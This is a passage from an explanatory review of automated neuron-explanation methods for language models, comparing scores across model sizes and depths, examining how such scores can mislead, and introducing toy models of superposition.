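In an invented example, a layer's score is 0.30 minus 0.005 times its number, counting from 0. A 12-layer model has an average layer number of 5.5, so its average score is about 0.27. A 48-layer model has an average layer number of 23.5, so its average score is about 0.18. Layers with the same number score the same in both models; layer 6, for example, scores 0.27 in each. The larger model looks much harder to explain only because its 36 additional layers come later and score lower.

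Comparing the same two models at equal relative depth leads to a different conclusion. Halfway up, the score is 0.27 in layer 6 of the small model and 0.18 in layer 24 of the large one. The larger model seems harder to explain at nearly every relative depth.

In a second invented case, scores depend only on relative depth, and a layer's score is 0.30 minus 0.10 times the fraction of the model's layers below it. The table shows both cases.

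| | Score depends on layer number: 12 layers | Score depends on layer number: 48 layers | Score depends on relative depth: 12 layers | Score depends on relative depth: 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Halfway up | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of all layers | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second case both models average 0.25, although scores fall with depth in each. This is a problem for OpenAI's suggestion as it stands, because every model has later layers. If they are harder to explain only because they are near the end, adding layers should not lower the average. The suggestion works if difficulty increases with the number of layers the text has already passed through. Otherwise, something else about larger models, such as more superposition or more abstract features, must make their neurons harder to explain at the same relative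 depth.

It is unclear whether comparing models at the same layer number or at the same relative depth is fairer. The same layer number makes sense if each layer adds a similar amount of processing, and the same relative depth makes sense if models spread similar stages of processing over however many layers they have. For example, layer 11 is the last layer of a 12-layer model and has to prepare the prediction of the next token, but in a 48-layer model it still has 36 layers after it.

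The scores in OpenAI's public datasets for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL are not directly comparable, but researchers could still check where scores start to fall within each model, since the method is the same for all of a model's layers. A decline starting at about the same layer number in both models would favour the first case in the table, while one starting at about the same relative depth would favour the second.

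The Pythia models would allow a cleaner test. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B have the same number of layers, so they should have the same average score if only the number of layers matters. Pythia 1B has fewer layers, so it should score higher than Pythia 410M despite having more than twice as many parameters. If it scored lower, the number of layers could not be the reason.

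## Scores from newer explainers on larger models

Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have received much higher scores than those in GPT-2 XL, even though Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all of the model's neurons in October 2024. Their descriptions scored 0.61 on average on a sample of 100 neurons, compared with 0.15 for GPT-2 XL in 2023. This appears to reverse the 2023 finding that larger models score lower, but Transluce also changed nearly every step of the method.

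### How Transluce wrote its descriptions

Choi and colleagues divided their text into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for final tests. The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts as ordinary text with markers around the most active tokens. This format produced higher-scoring descriptions than the list of tokens and activations used in 2023. The prompt also contained one worked example, taken from OpenAI's neuron puzzles. Adding more examples or asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores. The team suspects that both changes made the descriptions less varied.

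The method generates many candidate descriptions from slightly different prompts and keeps the best, so variety among the candidates matters. The excerpts for neuron 8883 in layer 31 include English, Russian and Italian passages with no common subject. Four of the five candidates shown scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A single attempt would probably have made this neuron look impossible to explain.

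To choose between candidates, the team gave each one a top-and-random score, using 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Prompting a large model to simulate every candidate would have been too slow, so the team fine-tuned a smaller simulator, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Given a description and a text, it predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

The team first trained a simulator on the real activations of about 2,100 neurons, paired with randomly chosen candidate descriptions, many of which were presumably poor. They used this simulator to pick the best candidate descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, then trained a second simulator on those.

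The team also had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates for the positive activations and 25 for the negative activations of every neuron in the model, and the team put the best of each 25 in the database. Additional candidates bring diminishing gains. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned version's results with 50.

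### Comparison with a human expert

One of the paper's authors described 100 random neurons by hand, using the same excerpts as the explainer. The annotator could revise a description after checking its score, and tried about three per neuron. The team then scored the best human and the best automated description on the held-out part of the text.

| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description scored higher |
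|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted as in 2023 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated descriptions scored slightly higher with both simulators, though they had 25 attempts against about three. Changing the simulator had a much larger effect, moving the average score for the same automated descriptions by 0.23, which is more than the average score of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Part of this change may be a real improvement, since fine-tuning should make a model better at simulating. But the team trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer, so it may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader would miss. The 0.38 is therefore the more cautious estimate of how well the descriptions work.

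Scores for the expert's descriptions and GPT-4o-mini's were correlated across neurons with every simulator the team used. Where GPT-4o-mini did badly, the expert tended to do badly too, so a weak explainer is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores that remained. The choice of test excerpts doesn't seem to be the reason either. When the team scored the automated descriptions of 100 neurons on two separate sets of text, the two sets of scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. However, the team scored both kinds of description with the same simulators, which may have failed to apply some correct descriptions.

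### Scores by layer

The average score in Llama-3.1-8B falls from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way up, and then rises. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with the original GPT-4o-mini and with an explainer based on Llama.

In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the first few layers. Llama's scores recover over the upper two thirds of the model, which does not fit well with OpenAI's suggestion that larger models score worse because later layers are harder to explain. The recovery might depend on the fine-tuned simulator, since Transluce did not publish scores by layer from the prompted one.

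In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores have two peaks, one for neurons with good descriptions and one for neurons with poor ones. A layer's average can therefore fall because more of its neurons are in the second group, even if neither group becomes harder to explain. If the two groups scored 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the average would be 0.55 with half the neurons in each group, and 0.45 with only 30 per cent in the better one.

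### What the comparison with GPT-2 XL can show

The two averages come from very different experiments.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version |
| Text | GPT-2 XL's training data | Web text and chat conversations |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, best of 25 |
| Format of excerpts | Tokens with activations | Text with active tokens marked |
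| Simulator | GPT-4 with a prompt | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
| Average score | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Using the prompted simulator for Llama makes the comparison a little fairer, with average scores of 0.38 for Llama and 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. The remaining gap of 0.23 combines the effect of the subject model with the effects of all the other changes. If the other changes added more than 0.23, Llama's neurons would be harder to explain than GPT-2 XL's despite their higher average score. Transluce did not apply its full method to GPT-2 XL, so the two averages don't show which model's neurons are easier to explain.

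Human descriptions also scored higher in the newer work, at 0.34 with the prompted simulator compared with 0.18 in 2023. Better explainer models cannot account for that increase. But the human writers also worked under different conditions, since Transluce's expert could see the scores and revise the descriptions.

The choice of text can change an average score by a similar amount. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used four collections of text to score the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, and the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the collections in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They also varied the sample of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices caused more variation in the scores than the design of the autoencoder did. Neuron scores probably also depend on these choices, though the effects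 may differ.

The jump from 0.15 to 0.61 is therefore good evidence that the method greatly affects the score, but not that larger models are easier to explain.

### Changing only the prompt

Lee and colleagues kept GPT-2 XL as the subject model and changed how the explainer's prompt presented the excerpts. They compared OpenAI's original format with four alternatives. The "Summary" prompt gives the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, and "Highlight" puts brackets around those tokens. The other two combine these methods, and one also includes the activation values. All four were shorter than the original. Summary averaged 959 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for the original.

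The team tested the prompts on random neurons from every layer, 960 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and 480 with GPT-4. The simulator was a version of GPT-3.5 in both cases.

| Explainer | Original prompt | Summary | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

With GPT-3.5, all four new prompts significantly improved the scores across the neurons tested, and the Summary prompt raised them to GPT-4's level. With GPT-4, no prompt was significantly better than another. Five authors also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-3.5's average rating rose from 3.5 with the original prompt to 4.3 with Summary. GPT-4's was 4.4 with both.

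A clumsy prompt had therefore lowered the weaker explainer's scores, but it cannot have been the main reason GPT-4 scored low in 2023. The gains were also far too small to explain the difference between GPT-2 XL and Llama.

The study also suggests that scores from different simulators may not be directly comparable. The researchers selected some neurons because their scores published by OpenAI were above 0.35. When they described these neurons again with GPT-4 and the original prompt, the average score was only 0.23. A weaker simulator probably explains some of the drop. Selection probably contributed too, because neurons chosen for high scores tend to include some whose first scores were raised by chance. The published descriptions had also gone through extra rounds of revision.

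### Describing several meanings separately

NeuronScope, a 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, produces a separate description for each of a neuron's meanings. Methods that use better prompts or more candidate descriptions still produce one description for each direction of the neuron's activation.

GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from top-activating excerpts, then splits them into single statements about when the neuron fires. An embedding model turns the statements into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the ones with similar meanings. The statement nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's description. GPT-4o then rewrites each description in up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round and keeping the highest-scoring one. The scores come from a simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B.

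For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, GPT-4o split three draft explanations into 16 statements, which the method reduced to six descriptions. In one, the neuron fires on plus signs that mark new lines in a code comparison. In another, it fires on the "#" that starts a Python comment. A third involves unfinished code. The six meanings are distinct, but nearly all relate to programming, so they don't amount to six unrelated features.

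Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the score before and after the rewriting step and the average number of meanings per neuron.

| Model | Layer | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| | 9 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| | 18 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 2.2 |
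| | 25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 2.3 |
| | 9 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.4 |
| | 18 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| | 25 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| | 10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 5.5 |
| | 20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| | 31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 4.5 |

Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. This gain comes from rewriting alone, because the method had already separated the meanings in both versions. The paper compares NeuronScope with Transluce's method only through example descriptions, so it does not show how much separating the meanings adds.

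Depth had no consistent effect on scores. They fell steadily with depth in Gemma and hardly changed in Qwen. In Llama they were lowest at layer 10, close to the low point Transluce found, and recovered by layer 20.

The final scores, averaged over the four layers, fell with model size, from 0.61 for Gemma to 0.57 for Qwen and 0.46 for Llama. But the models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. The number of meanings does not rise steadily with size, since it is about the same in Gemma and Qwen, which has about twice as many parameters, and then doubles in Llama. The most frequently active neurons may also be unusual, because a neuron that responds to many things has more chances to fire.

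### One method on several models

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) makes the most direct comparison between GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. Like NeuronScope, the PRISM method describes several meanings per neuron. It groups 1,000 strongly activating excerpts into five clusters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster. To test a description, the researchers generate new text that fits it and compare the neuron's activations on that text with its activations on control text. The score is the probability that the neuron is more active on the matching text, so chance is 0.5.

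When the researchers counted only the best of the five descriptions, GPT-2 XL's neurons scored 0.85 and Llama's 0.71. When they averaged all five, the scores were 0.65 and 0.52. As a check, they gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These mismatched descriptions averaged 0.52, the same as the Llama neurons' own descriptions.

When the same method was used on both models, the smaller one scored higher, the opposite of what one would infer from the scores of 0.15 and 0.61. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data. PRISM also uses only positive activations, which may lower Llama's score because its gated neurons can have large negative activations.

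Models of similar size can also have different scores. Paulo and colleagues used the same explainer and scorer for two models and found median fuzzing scores for neurons of 0.59 to 0.62 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.54 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer may suit one model family better than another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared models trained to describe the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B. With a language model as judge, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34 per cent.

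A fairer test would apply one explainer and one scorer to several sizes of the same model family. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the neurons of an established family in 2025 or 2026. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) came closest with a study of SAE features, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used Llama-3.1-70B to describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. Fuzzing scores increased with the size of the Pythia model.

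The scores also increased with model size when the researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers, so what the larger models had learned in training cannot explain that increase. The autoencoders grew with the models, from about 33,000 features for the smallest to about 262,000 for the largest. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific in a larger autoencoder, which would make them easier to recognise from a description. This effect would not apply to a model's own neurons, which are not part of a separately trained autoencoder, so the result does not contradict the 2023 finding about neurons.

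In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report a much smaller experiment on neurons. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and varied the number of neurons per layer. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from each model and scored the descriptions by detection. Its accuracy was 57 per cent with 256 neurons per layer, 61 per cent with 1,024 and 67 per cent with 8,192. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of a decline. The models differed only in width, and even the widest is tiny compared with GPT-2 XL.

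## How a score can mislead

Comparing scores between models only makes sense if a high score means the description is faithful. The descriptions that scored highest in 2023 are a good test of this, since readers would be most inclined to trust them.

### Precision and recall of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They count about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI announced only that there were more than 1,000.

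They treat a description as a claim that the neuron fires on every word or phrase that fits it, and on nothing else. Any activation above zero counts as firing. Two measures follow:

precision = fitting phrases on which the neuron fires / all fitting phrases tested

recall = fitting phrases on which the neuron fires / all tested phrases on which it fires

An overly broad description has low precision, and an overly narrow one has low recall. The researchers measured precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent of them valid. They measured recall by searching a large body of text for token sequences that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description.

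The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One description was "days of the week". If it had exactly these averages, its neuron would fire in 64% of the sentences that mention a day, and half of all the sentences in which it fired would not mention a day.

The real neuron fired in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not in one about shopping on a Thursday. It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and some of the days it missed had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that is missing from GPT-4's description.

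How could such a description score 0.8? Each score came from just ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the score suffers only if "2001" turns up in the random excerpts. If a fraction q of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of that is

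1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, about 99.5 per cent of tests would miss the mistake. The precision test is designed to include both years, so it gives this description a precision of 0.5.

Among the 300 neurons, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall. All of these neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range a higher score did not indicate a better description. The result does not show whether scores are useful over their whole range.

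The recall figure may understate how well the descriptions work. If a neuron fires strongly on days and very weakly on many other words, its description would have low recall even if it captured nearly all of the neuron's strong activity. OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions covered most of the top-activating behaviour. This objection applies less to precision, since a miss there means the neuron did not fire at all on something the description covers.

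The errors also show that some of the best-explained neurons are polysemantic. When a neuron fired outside its description, the inputs usually formed a coherent concept unrelated to the description. Other inputs were related to the description in ways GPT-4 did not identify. For example, the neuron for "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on major changes as on minor ones. In a sample of 100 descriptions with this kind of error, at least six involved opposites.

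Huang and colleagues tested only one model, so the effect of model size has to be inferred. The sample is ten excerpts whatever the model's size. If neurons in larger models respond to rarer things, random excerpts would reveal even fewer mistakes, and the scores would be too high more often. That would make larger models look easier to explain, so this fault probably did not cause the 2023 scores to decline with model size.

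### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can fire on a concept without the model using that neuron for anything. To test for this, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers can replace a neuron's activation in that run with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

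They applied this to groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions or plurals, which make up 27 per cent of all descriptions. For each concept they used two tasks, such as converting units or naming a capital city, with 256 pairs of prompts. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept and swapped different percentages of them, starting from the top. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and neurons that fired on the relevant tokens but little on others.

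Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as random neurons did. Only those chosen by descriptions about numbers changed the answers more often, and they still did so far less often than neurons chosen by the token-based ranking. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The model therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

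The test is weaker evidence about any individual description. The team found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. If hundreds of neurons together represent a number, even an accurate description of one of them would fail the test.

If single neurons generally matter less in larger models, as the French neurons in Pythia suggest, interventions on single neurons will probably fail more often in those models, even when the neurons' descriptions are right.

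### One meaning per text collection

A neuron's top-activating excerpts can suggest a clear meaning that disappears when the excerpts come from a different text collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this by comparing the same neuron's top sentences across collections. For neuron 221, three collections each suggested a different meaning. Across four collections, people found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

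The researchers attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and the narrowness of common text collections. In a simplified picture, each sentence is a point in space, similar sentences lie close together, and a neuron measures how far a point lies in one direction. The sentences in a collection occupy only part of the space. Those furthest in the neuron's direction are often close together and so have something in common, regardless of what the neuron responds to elsewhere. A second collection occupies a different part of the space, and its furthest sentences have something else in common.

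Testing a description on new excerpts does not solve this if the excerpts come from the same collection. For example, Choi and colleagues kept separate text for their final scores, but it came from the same mixture of web pages and chats. A description could do well on that mixture and fail on legal documents or novels.

The "neurons" in the BERT study are coordinates of the final layer's vector for a whole sentence, not MLP neurons. There is less reason to expect such coordinates to have a meaning of their own, and the illusion may be stronger there. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also found the illusion in mixtures of coordinates, and the Pythia neuron N111 looked quite different in two samples of text.

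It is unknown whether the illusion changes with model size. A text collection is equally narrow for small and large models, which suggests that the illusion stays the same. But a model that represents more features might have more ways to make the top sentences in a collection look alike, though this is speculation.

### The rest of the activation range

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50, an image classification network, comes from its strongest activations. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

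| Images included, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent matters over seven times as much as an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only about 1.5 per cent of the neuron's effect. An explainer that is given only images from the top of the range therefore misses nearly all of that effect.

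An explanation can describe one of a neuron's meanings and miss another. Neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Descriptions from earlier methods mention only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

s(x) = w₁·P(c₁ | x) + w₂·P(c₂ | x) + …

Here, s is the simulated activation for image x, P(c | x) is the probability that concept c appears in the image, and w is the concept's weight. Neuron 136 has weights of 2.78 for snowmobiles and 2.60 for skis, and smaller weights for other concepts. The method fits the weights on images from the whole activation range, so a concept that produces only weak activations can still appear in the description.

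The descriptions were scored on 10,000 images, without favouring those that activated the neuron most. The simulator and the explainer were different models, because a single model that misunderstood a concept could confirm its own mistake. The average correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.38, up from 0.19 with the best earlier method tested. The ablation score rose from 0.02 to 0.07, which is still close to the 0 that a constant prediction would get.

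The ablation score grew roughly with the square of the correlation across descriptions, so a description with a low or moderate correlation may reproduce very little of what the neuron does in the network. Oikarinen and Weng note that Bills and colleagues also found ablation scores very close to 0 for most language-model neurons on random excerpts.

The top 10 per cent of images account for 12 per cent of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50's first layer but 39 per cent in its last stage, so ignoring weaker activations misses less of a neuron's effect in later layers, at least in this network. The team also compared two vision transformers and found an average correlation of 0.35 for the smaller and 0.22 for the larger. However, the larger model also divides images into coarser patches, so size may not be the reason. The paper has no comparable measurements for language models of different sizes.

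### Features of networks that have learned nothing

If a high score meant that a description had captured something a model learned, descriptions of a model with random weights should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this with sparse-autoencoder features from three kinds of random Pythia model. One had its weights from before training, one had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one was random except for its trained token vectors. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that tokens no longer had a stable representation.

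The fuzzing score is the probability that the judge would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control with unstable token vectors scored close to 0.5.

Even a random network receives a consistent vector for each word, and its layers preserve much of that information, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on a single word. A judge can easily recognise such a feature. Features from the random models fired on "small", "tasks", "papers" or "trainers". Some descriptions were more complicated. One feature fired on "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something.

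To distinguish such features from more complex ones, the team measured how widely a feature's activations spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature that fires on one token has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, H increased in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way. The trained Pythia 6.9B also had features with a wide spread and a high score, which suggests that they responded to a meaning that many words share.

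The trained models had therefore learned something that the average score did not show. A score is evidence that a description predicts when a feature fires. It is evidence that the description also captures something the model learned only if the score is clearly higher than that of a random version of the same model.

This fault grew with model size in the experiment. The random versions of Pythia 70M scored lower than the trained model, but the gap narrowed in larger models. The autoencoders also grew with the models, so either increase could be the cause. Heap and colleagues did not score individual neurons, which in a random network may respond to too wide a mix of words to score well.

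In the random models, features with a wider spread also tended to have lower scores. This fits the idea that scores fall with depth because later neurons depend less on the current token, but the finding is about features, and extending it to neurons is an inference.

### The same word or the same meaning

Counts of polysemantic neurons can also mislead. A neuron that fires on "bank" both in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers may be detecting the word "bank", even though it seems to respond to two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how often this happens in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

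They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from a text collection in which people had labelled each word's meaning. For pairs of sentences, they compared the MLP activations at the chosen word in each, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the two activation vectors point in the same direction. The pairs fell into four groups, shown here with invented similarities.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
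|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different word | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Their measure of the influence of word form is

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In the invented case, R is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. Sharing a word adds 0.30 to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds 0.10, so an R of 0.5 means word form has three times the effect of meaning. An R of 0 would mean the two effects are equal.

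In all nine models, sharing a word increased the similarity more than sharing a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa also applied standard measures of polysemanticity to their dataset. For neurons that these measures classified as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form rather than involving genuinely different concepts.

The 57 per cent figure applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings, and the paper does not report it separately for each of the nine models. About 60 per cent of all sentence pairs in the dataset share the same word, so if the calculation used every pair, even neurons that ignored word form could produce a figure close to 57 per cent.

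The correction that Ait Hou and Hwa propose has a much smaller effect. In GPT-2, it removes the polysemantic label from 6.5 per cent of flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound. On this evidence, shared words inflate counts of polysemantic neurons, but most flagged neurons keep the label.

The effect of model size on this fault can be measured directly. The table gives R for the token vectors that enter the model, the first MLP layer and the layer where R is lowest.

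| Model | Parameters | Token vectors | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Word form has more influence in the first layer of the larger models, but much of that difference is already present in their token vectors. The lowest values of R are similar at every size. Averaged over all layers, R is about 0.48 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Llama-2-70B, which has about 600 times as many parameters. Shared words therefore seem to inflate polysemanticity about equally in small and large models, so they would not make larger models look more polysemantic.

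Depth makes a bigger difference, with R falling from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last. This also fits the idea that later neurons depend less on particular words, though Ait Hou and Hwa did not score any descriptions.

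## Superposition and its effect on the score

Superposition may be one reason explanation scores fell as models grew, but it is hard to observe in a language model because nobody has a list of the features the model represents. Researchers have therefore studied it in toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data with known features.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. The input x contains one number per feature. The network multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights W to get a shorter vector h, then rebuilds the list from h:

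h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in h that represents feature i. Features i and j interfere unless Wᵢ and Wⱼ are perpendicular, in which case feature i has no effect on the output for feature j.

In the artificial data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

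L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

With five features and only two dimensions, the network represents more features when they are active less often. When the features are nearly always active, it represents only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature is inactive 80 per cent of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

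Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart (cosine about 0.31), and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart (cosine about −0.81). Suppose all the vectors have length 1, there is no offset, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The network then produces the following output.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
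| After ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

ReLU removes the negative interference, which leaves a squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. A network that represents only two of the five features has no error when one of those two is active, but an error of 1 when one of the other three is. If all five are equally common and important, its average error is 0.6, so the pentagon is better as long as features appear one at a time. The pentagon is worse if all five are active with a value of 1. The five vectors then cancel out, so h contains no information and the error is 5, compared with 3 for the two-feature network.

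Rare features can share dimensions because they are seldom active together. If each of five features is active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, about 80 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. All five are active together on only one input in 100,000.

A negative offset can remove the remaining interference. With an offset of about −0.45 and vectors of length 1.2, the output in the example is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. However, weaker values come out too low, so an input of 0.5 becomes about 0.28.

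Elhage and colleagues show that superposition depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. Even with the ReLU, a feature can be too rare to be worth representing. In one experiment, a network represented five equally important features as a pentagon. When one feature was made about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

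### When superposition makes neurons polysemantic

Each of the two coordinates of h responds to several features in the pentagon, but the mix depends only on an arbitrary choice of axes. As with the vectors passed between a transformer's layers, rotating h leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. We can therefore learn little about neurons from these mixed responses.

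*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that coordinates can look polysemantic even without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can have perpendicular directions and therefore not interfere. But if those directions lie at 45° to the axes, both coordinates respond to both features.

MLP neurons form a privileged basis, so their axes are not arbitrary. When two features share a neuron, the nonlinear function acts on their sum rather than on each feature separately. This creates pressure during training to align features with neurons, but superposition limits how many can align. To study this, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The table shows the best solutions they found for ten features and five neurons.

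| How often each feature is active | What the neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature per neuron |
| 20–50% | Three features with their own neurons, three sharing two neurons |
| About 15% | Two features with their own neurons, five sharing three neurons |
| About 12% | One feature with its own neuron, six sharing four neurons |
| 5–8% | Eight features sharing all five neurons |
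| 4% or less | Each feature represented by a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. If every feature in the last row had a different pair, each neuron would therefore respond to four features. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so an ordinary network may have a less tidy arrangement.

Another experiment trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Neurons again became polysemantic as the features became rarer, starting with the neurons for the least important features. Many had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features.

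Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles earlier observations of language models, but caution that it is unclear which of their results apply to real networks. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia also respond to many unrelated inputs, as expected under superposition.

### Sharing out capacity

The same network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons because some features are worth more space than others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

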